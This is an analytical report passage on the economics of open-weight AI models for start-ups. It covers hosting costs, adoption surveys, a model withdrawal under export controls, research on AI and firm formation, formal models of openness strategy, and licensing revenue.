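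Over a month of 730 hours, this server would cost $14,600 and could produce about 13 billion tokens. The start-up's 2 billion would use only 15 percent of that capacity, so it would pay $7.30 per million, more than the API price of $4.40. It would need to use about 25 percent to break even. If all its requests came during 176 working hours and it could rent the server for those hours alone, the bill would drop to $3,520. A second server, in case one failed, would double these costs, and the salary of an engineer to maintain the servers could exceed the rent.

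For most small firms, buying an open-weight model by the token will be cheaper than hosting a large one, because an inference provider's customers have different peak hours and keep its servers busier. Hosting makes more sense for a firm with steady demand, confidential records or a task that a small model can handle. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader on the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below the leader.

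### What stops developers from using open models in products

In May 2026 the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI functions to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51 percent of the developers using open models ran them in production (in a product or service that people relied on), compared with 63 percent of those using closed models.

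That 12-point gap comes mostly from larger companies. Among professional developers using closed models, 54 percent of those at businesses with 2 to 50 employees had them in production, compared with 73 percent at companies with more than 1,000 employees. For open models, the share stayed between 53 and 57 percent regardless of company size. A small firm is therefore about as likely to get an open model into production as a closed one.

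Developers who used open models named the first five obstacles in this table most often. Model performance, listed last for comparison, was among the least cited:

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Cost of infrastructure or computing | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
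| Model performance | 17% |

SlashData attributes the difficulty of getting open models into production mainly to a lack of good tools for hosting, updating and managing them. It reasons that if the main barrier were money or expertise, large companies would get open models into production more often than small ones, as they do with closed models. Developers who had given up on open models complained more about operating them than those who stayed, but no more about cost or compliance, which fits this explanation. Large companies may also have stricter approval procedures that suit an established supplier with a contract, and better tools wouldn't change that.

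Adoption figures are a poor measure of how much work each kind of model does, because they count a developer who tried an open model for one small feature the same as one who built a company on it. Mozilla isn't a neutral sponsor because it campaigns for open technology, although it published results that don't suit that campaign.

Closed developers solve some of these problems for their customers. Mozilla notes that their services usually include evidence of an independent security audit, support for American rules on health records, and an option for customers not to have their data kept. Anthropic will also keep processing inside the United States for a 10 percent surcharge on Fable 5. A five-person firm that wants to sell to hospitals would struggle to arrange all this for its own server. It could get some of these assurances from an inference provider, but it would have to check each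 one.

### When a supplier has to withdraw its model

Customers of a closed model can lose access to it for reasons unrelated to the quality of the service. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, called this an "effective banning" of Fable 5. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5 through their clouds, but this gives customers little protection because all three need Anthropic's permission to supply it.

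Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the withdrawal. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reports that by the end of the month it led the models still available. Z.ai published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, and at least eight other companies hosted the model. Customers could switch hosts if one failed, or keep a copy of the weights that no supplier could take back.

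That protection has limits. Governments can restrict open releases as well as closed ones. Z.ai is on an American trade blacklist, so a firm with government customers might not be able to use its models. A hosted open-weight model can also run short of computing capacity, as Moonshot's did after the launch of Kimi K3. Three weeks without Fable 5 would have done little harm to a firm that could use another closed model instead.

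A firm that avoids these risks by running its own server becomes responsible for the server's security. It has to install updates for the operating system and the software that runs the model, and it has less time to do so than firms once had. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Much of the software for running open-weight models is also open source, so attackers can read its fixes too. A start-up with no one to install updates while its only engineer is on holiday may be safer with an inference provider, even if it has to send its data to that provider.

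A cheaper precaution is to keep an open-weight model in reserve. If an inference provider charges by the token, the start-up pays almost nothing until it needs the model. The main expense is testing, as with any change of model. The start-up would have to repeat those tests after each significant change to its product, or it might find out during an outage that the substitute no longer works.

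## Do open models help people start and grow companies?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of similar founders, only some of whom could download a model's weights. Without one, researchers can't tell whether a founder who saved money with an open-weight model would have started the same company with a closed one. The closest evidence concerns open AI tools and start-up funding, and what researchers did after Meta released its LLaMA model. Research on generative AI and new firms is less direct because it mostly measures the effect of closed products. Research on open-source software is about a different technology, but it has the longest record and covers the most countries, so it is a good place to start.

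### Open-source software and new ventures

Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023), in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, compared how much programmers in each country contributed to GitHub, the main website for open-source code, with how many technology companies people founded there the following year. A version in Wright's doctoral dissertation covers up to 207 countries from 2000 to 2016. It counts contributions in commits, which are saved changes to code, and takes the number of new ventures from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups. The basic equation is

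$$\log(1+V_{i,t}) = \alpha + \beta \log(1+G_{i,t-1}) + \text{controls} + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *V* is the number of new ventures in country *i* in year *t*, *G* is the number of commits the year before, and *γ* captures anything that affected all countries in the same year. The controls are population, income per person, internet use and the skills of the workforce. The coefficient *β* is roughly the percentage increase in ventures that goes with 1 percent more commits. The researchers also applied the method to funding and acquisitions:

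| Outcome in the following year | Increase with 1% more commits |
|---|---|
| New IT ventures | 0.2–0.4% |
| New open-source software ventures | 0.03–0.1% |
| Number of venture financing deals | 0.2–0.5% |
| Value of those deals | 0.4–0.8% |
| Acquisitions of IT companies | 0.1–0.3% |

At the low end, a country with twice as many commits as an otherwise similar one would have about 16 percent more new IT ventures. The average country had 24 a year, so that would mean about four more.

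A lively start-up scene also produces a lot of code, so Wright and her co-authors looked for instrumental variables, which are factors that change GitHub activity but affect start-ups in no other way. They used economic slowdowns in countries with many skilled people, on the theory that programmers with less paid work contribute more to open projects. They also used government policies that favour open-source software. With these instruments, *β* rose from 0.22 to between 0.38 and 0.39.

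If start-ups had been causing the GitHub activity, this correction should have lowered the estimate. Wright suggests the estimate rose because the instruments reduce errors in measuring GitHub activity. But the instruments may also affect start-ups directly. Some programmers who lose their jobs in a slowdown start companies, and some of the government policies were meant to develop the local IT workforce. The researchers also couldn't compare each country only with its own past, because too little changed within countries over the period. In the published abstract, they say only that they "cannot reject a causal interpretation". An earlier working paper with the same title, listed under Nagle and Greenstein (2020), gave a somewhat wider range for new ventures, 0.1 to 0.5 percent.

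The link was stronger in countries with a skilled workforce, so open code seems to have helped people who already had the skills to use it. The instrumental-variable estimates of *β* were 0.31 to 0.42 in countries above the median for human capital. Below the median, they were 0.03 and 0.24, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

Better evidence on concentration comes from a patent pool called The Commons, which IBM and an open-source organisation set up in 2005. Open-source developers could use its patents without paying. Wen and Ceccagnoli (2013) found that more start-ups launched open-source products in software markets where the pool had grown more. The effect was larger where a few companies owned most of the patents. A later version, *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, also credits IBM's promise not to enforce its patents against open-source developers. IBM may have opened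 patents in markets it expected to grow anyway, but this is one of the few studies of who entered a market after a large company gave up a specific form of control.

Neither result necessarily applies to AI models. Commits measure contributions to open-source projects rather than use of them. A programmer who contributes learns from other people's code, may meet a co-founder and can show investors her work. Someone who only downloads a model gets none of these benefits, and outsiders can rarely improve a large model's original weights the way they can fix a bug in a program. A copied program also costs almost nothing to run, whereas a model uses expensive hardware for every answer. But a model can write much of a founder's code, so open models may help people without the skills that open-source software required.

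### Cheap AI and new firms

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that start-up formation rose by 20 percent in American industries with high exposure to generative AI, relative to less exposed ones, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They based each industry's exposure on what people use Claude for:

$$E_n = \sum_o s_{on} A_o$$

*A* is the exposure score of occupation *o*, and *s* is that occupation's share of jobs in industry *n*. If 30 percent of an industry's workers were programmers with a score of 0.5 and the rest had a score of 0.1, the industry would score 0.22.

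The researchers then compared the change in exposed industries with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if new companies rose from 100 to 130 a month in exposed industries and from 100 to 110 in the others, they would attribute the extra 20 to AI. The method assumes that, without AI, both groups would have grown at the same pace. The actual increase was statistically detectable from the first quarter of 2023 and grew over time. It also appeared in places with little venture capital (investment in young companies in return for shares). Start-ups founded in exposed industries after AI spread had about 25 percent fewer employees, but there were so many of them that total employment in new firms in those industries rose by 7 percent.

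*AI as Cofounder* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks at places in China instead of industries. It divides the country into hexagons of about five square kilometres and maps 12.8 million companies registered between 2021 and 2024. It then compares hexagons that had many AI patents before ChatGPT's release with others in the same city. After the release, the AI-rich areas gained about five more new firms per quarter than expected from the comparison. The average across all areas was 4.82 new firms per quarter, but the AI-rich areas started from a much higher level, so entry there did not double. Another version of the study, *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), estimates that the effect added about 410,000 firms nationwide over two years, or 6 percent of all new firms.

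Small companies accounted for the whole increase. AI-rich areas gained 7.7 small firms per quarter and lost 3.1 large ones. The share of founders who had recently started another company fell slightly, which suggests that AI helped beginners. But retail gained the most, and software and IT services showed no detectable change, which is surprising if help with programming was an important cause.

China also began lifting its strict Covid restrictions a week after ChatGPT's release, which may have encouraged people to open shops and restaurants. Comparing areas within the same city removes the citywide effects of the reopening. Areas rich in patents unrelated to AI saw no similar rise, which also counts against the reopening as the explanation. The reopening could still explain part of the increase if AI-rich districts, with their offices and universities, recovered faster than their neighbours.

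Both studies centre on ChatGPT, a closed product, and Bena and colleagues also measured exposure from the use of another closed product. Their period of AI diffusion starts with Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights, but they don't estimate its effect separately. OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT in China, so founders there may have used Chinese models, including open-weight ones. Company registrations don't record which model a founder used, if any. The studies therefore show what may happen when capable AI becomes cheap and easy to use, regardless of who controls it.

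The timing suggests that open-weight language models had little to do with the first part of the American increase. The increase was visible by early 2023, but Meta didn't allow commercial use of its Llama models until that July. Open models may have contributed more later, as they improved and pushed down prices.

Some of the new firms may also exist mainly on paper. One of Bena and colleagues' sources counts applications for an employer identification number, and some applicants never hire anyone. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, examined US job records through the first quarter of 2026 and found no link between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs created at new workplaces. This result is hard to reconcile with the 7 percent rise in employment, which comes from different official data. Their economic model predicts a long delay before new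 products create jobs, but they acknowledge that the records would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

### Evidence about open models

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, studied the release of LLaMA on 24 February 2023 by comparing the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of about 4,800 programmers on popular non-AI projects. The researchers' activity dipped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then rose. Habibi estimates an increase of 40 to 140 percent, depending on the period and method.

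The percentages make the change look larger than it was. Habibi measured each person's activity relative to their own earlier average, so going from one contribution a week to three counts as a 200 percent rise. In absolute terms, the researchers made about 0.8 more contributions a week than expected from the comparison group's trend.

LLaMA may not have caused all of this. The researchers' activity was already rising faster than the other programmers' before the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after it. Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, when he used only the days before GPT-4. He had no data on who used LLaMA, which he acknowledges makes it hard to claim cause and effect.

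The study is reasonable evidence that an open release can stimulate research, some of which may later lead to new companies, but it offers little evidence about start-ups. LLaMA's first licence barred commercial use, so a start-up couldn't have legally sold a product built on it. Public code contributions rose among academics, but the increase among researchers in industry was too small to distinguish from chance.

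Surveys look more directly at business use but don't measure cause and effect. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* summarises research Meta commissioned from the Linux Foundation. It reports that 89 percent of organisations using AI use open-source AI in some form, and that smaller businesses adopt it at a higher rate than larger ones. Two-thirds of the organisations surveyed believed open-source AI was cheaper to deploy than proprietary models.

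Meta had an interest in these answers because it was promoting Llama at the time. A company might also count as using open models "in some form" if it used one for a single minor task. Every organisation in the survey already existed, so the results can't show whether open models helped anyone start one.

The study closest to this question is less encouraging. Impink and Wright (2025), in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with open AI tools?*, matched software start-ups that used open-source generative AI to develop their products with similar ones that didn't. The start-ups that used it raised about 15 percent less funding, and the difference was larger in markets where many competitors had also adopted AI. But start-ups aiming at broad markets raised about 30 percent more if they adopted AI within six months of its release.

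Impink and Wright conclude that a tool gives a company little advantage once competitors can easily adopt it too. This should apply especially to open weights, since anyone can download the same file. If an insurance start-up's product is little more than an open-weight model with a good set of instructions, a competitor can build a similar one in weeks. The start-up also needs something hard to copy, such as its customers' corrections or a contract with a large insurer.

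It's uncertain how much of the result is due to openness. A version dated August 2025, *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?*, gives the same percentages in its abstract but refers only to generative AI, not open source. Matching also can't rule out that start-ups turned to AI because they were already struggling to raise money. And some may have raised less because AI had made their products cheaper to build.

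### The claim that 80 percent of start-ups use Chinese open models

Martin Casado, a partner at the large American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told The Economist in 2025 that if a start-up pitching to his firm used an open-source model, there was about an 80 percent chance that the model was Chinese. His remark covered only start-ups that used open-source models, but the figure is widely repeated as if it covered all AI start-ups, which would suggest that start-ups already depend on open models. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models*, for example, attributes the broader claim to partners at the firm.

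Casado later put the share of start-ups using open models at 20 to 30 percent. The share using Chinese open models would then be

$$0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.8 \times 0.3 = 24\%$$

Even this was one investor's impression of the companies that had asked his firm for money, which were probably more ambitious than most new businesses and more likely to be in software. Use of Chinese open-weight models has grown a lot since then, so the true share may now be higher. But even an accurate figure wouldn't show how many companies exist because of open models, since a start-up that uses Qwen today might have used a cheap closed model if Qwen didn't exist.

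### Starting, growing and staying independent

AI can help people start companies without helping them raise money. In *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Cao and Bhatia (2025) studied Product Hunt, a website where people launch digital products. First launches rose 42 percent in categories with high use of generative AI, relative to other categories. The effect was twice as large for founders without management experience. On average, AI had almost no effect on a venture's chance of raising venture capital, although founders with a technical background did better.

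If more companies launch and the chance of funding stays the same, more companies get funded. Suppose a category had 100 launches a year, of which ten won funding. With 142 launches and the same success rate, about 14 would. But Cao and Bhatia didn't estimate this total, and investors may not have had the money for four more.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found larger benefits for existing companies. They followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021. After ChatGPT's release, those with more exposure to AI were 21 percent more likely to receive venture funding and did better on sales, with fewer staff. The researchers estimate that a start-up whose tasks were all exposed would have cut its staff by 8 percent. The average start-up had 31 percent of its tasks exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5 percent if the effect is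 proportional.

New companies also became 6 percent more common in the markets most exposed to AI, a much smaller increase than the 20 percent Bena and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues counted only start-ups that might attract venture capital, so they would miss a new corner shop or a one-person consultancy. Venture capital firms active in exposed markets made 7 percent more investments, and their average first investment was 12 percent smaller. The smaller investments fit Impink and Wright's finding that AI users raised less, since a company with fewer employees needs less money.

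It's too early to say how many of these companies will last. ChatGPT is only four years old, and commercially usable Llama models are even newer. Esposito and Zhang describe a study by Marchesi and Tang that found firm entry rose by over 10 percent and survival also improved, but that study too covers generative AI in general. A wave of new firms can take a long time to matter, as it did in the computing era. By 1998, American firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of workers on company payrolls. In that period, each year's new firms together employed about 80 percent as many people after five years as they had at the start.

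According to *Open Source Innovation by Software Startup Firms* (2025), American software start-ups that took part in open-source projects were more likely to be bought or to go public, particularly if they also held patents. Investors count both outcomes as a success, but the two affect concentration differently. A start-up that sells itself to Google makes Google larger, while one that goes public can stay independent.

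Start-up funding has meanwhile become extremely concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 percent of all venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data cited in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*.

This is compatible with a rise in the number of new companies. A developer of frontier models needs billions of dollars for chips, while a start-up that builds on someone else's model might need $1 million or nothing. A thousand such companies raising $1 million each would barely change OpenAI and Anthropic's share. So the studies of entry support at most the weak form of the case for open models, which is that AI has probably made it easier to start a company and open models may have helped by making AI cheaper. They offer little support for the strong form, since the two best-funded start-ups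 sell access to closed models and can spend the money on computing power and staff.

Investors may still turn out to be wrong about OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios argues that powerful, cheap open-weight models such as Kimi K3 threaten the returns that venture funds have promised from the two companies. If those returns disappoint, pension funds and other institutions may put less money into venture funds, and start-ups with no connection to either company could suffer too. But the article acknowledges that its writer gave a similar warning after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Both companies' revenues have grown enormously since then.

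### How to isolate the effect of open weights

None of these studies separates the effect of openness from that of low prices, but an experiment could. Researchers would recruit people who plan to start a company and give them all the same model. A random half could download the weights, adapt them and run them wherever they liked, while the other half could use the model only through its developer's API. Within each half, researchers would randomly assign people to pay either the normal price or a low one. Comparing the two access groups would show the effect of openness, and comparing the two price groups would show the effect of low prices.

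The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference in survival at the usual level of statistical significance, each half needs roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

founders, where *p* is the share of companies that survive and *δ* is the difference to be detected. If about half of the companies last three years and open weights improve survival by five percentage points, *n* is 1,600, or 3,200 founders in all. The researchers should also record revenue, funding, who owns each company at the end, and how much of its spending goes to its largest supplier.

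The experiment would need a model that nobody else could download, or the second half could get the weights elsewhere. A developer would therefore have to share unpublished weights with 1,600 strangers and trust them not to leak the file. The experiment would also miss effects on the whole market. When a developer publishes weights, closed models may become cheaper for all founders, and each founder also faces more competitors with the same tool.

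Researchers could measure those wider effects by studying real releases. Developers sometimes offer a model through an API before they publish its weights. Researchers could compare how company formation changes after publication in industries that particularly need the weights, perhaps because they handle confidential records, with how it changes in other industries. However, the time between API access and publication may be too short to show an effect, and founders who expect the weights may start work before they are published. A developer's unexpected decision to publish the weights of an existing closed model would be a better test.

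In either case, researchers would need to know which model each company uses and where it runs. Company registers and job records don't contain this information, but statistical agencies could collect it by adding a question or two to their regular business surveys.

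## Why companies release models and when they stop

A company that publishes a model's weights pays for the training and then lets competitors sell the result. It can still benefit if the free model brings in customers for something else it sells, or if the release hurts a rival more than it hurts the company. These reasons weaken once the company wants to sell the model itself, and several developers have withheld or restricted their best models at that point.

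### How a free model can make money

Nvidia has the simplest motive. Every model needs chips, so Nvidia can still earn money from a customer who leaves a closed model for an open-weight one, and each new inference provider has to fill a data centre with chips. Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models, and in July 2026 its founder, Jensen Huang, led a joint letter in support of open models. OpenAI and Google signed it and Anthropic declined, according to *开闭源之争再起* (2026), an article from Caixin's Chinese edition, 财新网. Signing required little of OpenAI and Google, since they could keep their strongest models closed.

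Alibaba publishes Qwen3-32B under the Apache 2.0 licence and charges customers to fine-tune or run it on Alibaba's cloud servers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement as its main example and notes that IBM does the same with its Granite models. IBM also earns money from models it didn't train. In February 2025 it added two models derived from DeepSeek's R1 to its business platform, according to the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 (*Kimi也要“入关”了？*, 2026). DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT licence, so IBM didn't need to pay for it.

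Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a free model could weaken other companies' products with little harm to its own. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) cites Meta's 2024 statement that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". A company that doesn't sell access loses nothing when a free substitute forces closed developers to cut their prices. Business Standard reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's models sharply reduced prices within a few months in 2024, and that the rest of the market had to respond. It is harder to establish whether Meta intended to weaken its competitors. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said publicly that the aim was to gain market share and build an ecosystem around Meta.

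An ecosystem here means the developers who know a company's models and build on them. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Some of these people will rent Alibaba's servers or recommend Qwen to an employer, although a derivative can also be just a student's experiment.

A developer that releases a model can also learn from what its users publish, such as fine-tuning recipes, bug reports and collections of preferred answers. It can't see the work that companies do privately on their own servers, and its competitors can study the same public material. Competitors can also build on the model itself, as DeepSeek did when it based one version of R1 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Because the same fine-tuning software supports both models, a company that had adapted Qwen could reuse part of its work if it moved to DeepSeek.

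### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

Xu and colleagues turned this problem into a formal model, which they revised in November 2026. An incumbent developer, such as Alibaba, sells access to its AI model. A deployer, such as the insurance start-up, adapts that AI model for its own customers. An entrant offers an equally capable alternative in the second of two periods.

In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or a low fee, *w*<sub>1</sub>, for each unit of use. It also chooses its openness, *η*<sub>1</sub>, which covers anything that makes adaptation cheaper, including weights, documentation, tools and licence terms. The deployer then decides how much effort, *Q*<sub>1</sub>, to put into adaptation. More effort makes a better product, which people use more, so *Q*<sub>1</sub> also stands for the amount of use. The deployer's profit is

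$$(\theta - w_1)Q_1 - \frac{cQ_1^2}{1+\eta_1}$$

where *θ* is its revenue per unit of use and *c* sets the cost of adaptation. Profit is highest when

$$Q_1 = \frac{(1+\eta_1)(\theta - w_1)}{2c}$$

so a lower fee or greater openness leads the start-up to invest more.

In the second period the start-up can stay or switch, and it has something to carry over either way. If it stays, its experience divides the cost of further adaptation by 1 + *kQ*<sub>1</sub>, where *k* measures how useful that experience is. If it switches, the public tools and knowledge that the incumbent released divide the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1 + *η*<sub>1</sub>. Both developers now charge the low fee and open up fully, because there is no later period to protect. The start-up therefore stays if

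$$kQ_1 \ge \eta_1$$

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering. In Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens fully and accepts that the start-up will leave. In Defend, it keeps the high fee but limits openness just enough to make the start-up stay. In Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the start-up uses the model more and gains more experience with it. That experience lets the incumbent be more open than in Defend without losing the start-up.

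One example in the paper sets *θ* at 5, *c* at 1, the two fees at 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness at 1.5. The table shows the incumbent's total profit under each strategy, with the highest in bold.

| Value of *k* | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.26 | 7.81 | 8.80 | **9.49** | 1.41 |

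When *k* is 0.20, for example, the incumbent sets openness at 0.33 under Defend. The start-up's effort is then 1.67, and 0.20 × 1.67 is also 0.33, so this openness is just enough to keep the start-up. The incumbent earns 4.17 in the first period and 3.75 in the second. Under Harvest, it would earn 7.81 in the first period and nothing in the second.

Openness falls sharply when *k* passes about 0.19 and jumps back up at about 0.24. A company may therefore become less open because its customers have become worth keeping, even if its technology and costs have not changed.

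The theory leaves out an important consequence of open weights. The start-up could run the AI model itself or buy access from another host. If the licence is permissive, other hosts can undercut a high fee, so Alibaba couldn't easily follow the Harvest strategy with an Apache-licensed model. The theory fits better when the licence keeps large hosts out, or when the developer opens up its tools and documentation but not its weights.

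### When compulsory openness backfires

If a government requires full openness, the incumbent can no longer keep the start-up in the second period, so it has no reason to attract the start-up with a low fee in the first. It switches to Harvest and raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5.

When *k* is 0.26, the start-up's effort falls from 5.42 to 3.13 in the first period. It rises slightly in the second, from 13.55 to 14.06, because the entrant's model is easier to adapt. Total welfare, the sum of all three companies' profits and the benefit to users, falls by 13.0 in the first period and rises by 8.4 in the second. Overall it drops from 158.7 to 154.2, an outcome Xu and colleagues call an openness trap.

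In this example, the same requirement lowers welfare only if *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4 percent of the range the model allows. At a *k* of 0.25, it raises welfare from 145.4 to 154.2. A company that would have chosen Defend becomes more open without raising its fee, so welfare always rises. The requirement has no effect on a company that would have chosen Harvest, because that company was already fully open.

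The trap also requires the start-up's experience to be almost useless with any other model. In an extension where some of that experience carries over to the entrant's model, Xu and colleagues find that the trap disappears unless experience helps more than fifty times as much with the incumbent's model as with the entrant's. That seems unrealistic for the insurance start-up, because its collection of difficult claims and correct answers would help it test any model. If the rule covered weights, rival hosts would probably weaken the trap further by making it hard for the incumbent to raise its fee.

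The result is therefore a poor general argument against openness requirements, though it is a good reason to check how a developer's prices would respond to them. Subsidies can also change prices. Suppose the government pays the start-up 0.5 for each unit it uses. In a version of the example with a low fee of 0.8 and a *k* of 0.185, the subsidy makes the high fee more profitable, and the incumbent moves from Dominate to Defend. The start-up pays 2.5 and gets 0.5 back, so its net cost rises from 0.8 to 2.0, and its first-period effort falls from 3.43 to 2.08.

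At much lower values of *k*, a subsidy can instead move the incumbent from Defend to Harvest. The incumbent then opens up fully, and all three companies and their users gain, though the calculation doesn't deduct the cost to taxpayers. Both changes happen only where the incumbent was already close to switching strategies.

If the incumbent and the start-up merge, the start-up no longer pays a fee, so it invests more at first. But in the basic version, it can't switch to the entrant's model, even if that model is cheaper to adapt. With the values in the table, a merger lowers welfare if *k* is below about 0.18 and raises it above that. The harm is smaller if the merged company may use the entrant's model for some of its work.

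### Estimating the return on openness

Jamison and Yu tried to measure how much developers gain from openness now and how much they expect to gain later. They followed 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. For each month they counted how many developers on Hugging Face had built on each model. They also scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six components, such as its licence and what its developer had disclosed about the training data. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.83 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42.

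More open models attracted more developers, but the effect weakened as models became more capable. In their regression, the effect of openness on adoption is

$$6.453 - 14.923\,q$$

where *q* is a model's intelligence score on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is clearly positive at the median score of 0.17 but becomes negative above 0.43. Jamison and Yu suggest that the strongest models are too large for most people to run themselves, so being allowed to download one is worth less to them.

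Across 62 pairs of successive models, 100 additional developers building on the first model were associated with a rise of about 0.05 in the second model's intelligence score, after controlling for the first model's quality and the second's size. This is a large effect, but the evidence is statistically weak, and developers may choose a company they already expect to improve.

The headline result is that the short-run benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. No company publishes that cost, so Jamison and Yu inferred it. They assumed that each company picks the level of openness at which a little more would cost exactly as much as it brings in:

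$$\text{marginal cost} = \phi X_1 + \nu X_2$$

*X*<sub>1</sub> reflects the developers that extra openness attracts now, and *X*<sub>2</sub> reflects how much their work improves the next model. The coefficients *φ* and *ν* convert these into value for the company.

To estimate the cost, they had to assume a value for *φ*, and they chose 2.5. They fitted a cost curve to the companies' actual choices, then used it to estimate *φ* again and got 0.03, about 80 times smaller. When they tried to repeat the process until the assumed and estimated values agreed, the calculation became unstable. Starting from 1 or 5 instead of 2.5 changed the estimated costs enormously, but the estimated long-run benefit was still larger than the short-run one.

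I wouldn't put much weight on the "less than half" figure. The equation also has no term for other motives, such as recruiting researchers or pleasing a government, so its estimate of long-run value may include these. Comparisons between companies are somewhat more informative. Of the four companies with separate estimates, only Qwen had a short-run benefit clearly above zero, which makes sense for a company that sells hosting. The estimates for Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

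### Meta closes its models, then reopens one

Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which customers could use only through Meta's own apps and API. Companies that had built on Llama could keep the weights they had, but they couldn't download the new model.

Meta again published a large model on 15 October. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights that can run on two linked Apple desktop computers. Meta says the release reflects its belief that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like.

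Meta kept its best model, Muse Wonder, closed when it released Muse Spark Open. It had introduced Muse Wonder a few days earlier and withheld it for reasons of security and performance, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Wonder close to the best models from OpenAI and Google. He thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and Meta had already released version 1.3 by then.

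The new licence is also restrictive. A company that uses the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. Products must display "Built with Muse", and users must accept rules on how they use the model. Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

Meta became less open when it began to sell access to its models, which is roughly what Xu and colleagues' theory predicts for a company that starts to value keeping its customers. The change also fits the view that a company gives up more revenue by releasing a model near the frontier, because that model could earn more as a paid product. By October, Muse Spark was no longer Meta's best product, so giving it away meant losing less revenue.

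But the theory assumes that each developer offers one model at a time, and Meta now offers several. It also can't rule out Meta's own explanation. The model a company would most like to sell is usually the one that could do the most harm in the wrong hands, so commercial and safety motives both favor withholding it. We could tell the motives apart if a company published its most profitable model, or withheld one it had no hope of selling.

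Other developers divide their models in a similar way. OpenAI published its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed, while Alibaba releases small Qwen models under a permissive licence and its largest under a restrictive one. A start-up can reasonably expect a steady supply of free models that are small or slightly out of date, but it shouldn't depend on a particular company to keep publishing its best work.

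### Can open development pay for itself?

Mozilla reported in July 2026 that open models had a third of use but 4 percent of revenue, and warned that the value they create isn't flowing back to the people who make them. Even if the two shares came from the same period, the low share of revenue could simply reflect low prices. To keep going, a developer needs enough income to pay for its next model, however small its share of the market.

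Suppose that the next model will cost *T*. The developer earns *S* from its own service and keeps a fraction *m* of that after paying for chips and electricity. Other hosts earn *H* from the same model and pass on a fraction *r*. The developer breaks even if

$$mS + rH \ge T$$

A hypothetical developer's next model will cost $100 million. The developer has sales of $150 million and keeps 40 percent, or $60 million. Under a permissive licence, other hosts pay it nothing (*r* is zero), so it is $40 million short however popular its model is with them. If they paid it 30 percent of their revenue from the model, that revenue would have to reach about $133 million to close the gap.

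Moonshot is trying something close to this. The licence for Kimi K3 lets companies use the model internally for free, but a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million over any 12 months. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article by Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), explains that exceeding this threshold starts a negotiation rather than triggering a fixed fee. In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3. The companies still had to settle which revenue to count, how much usage data Moonshot would receive and who would audit the number of tokens sold.

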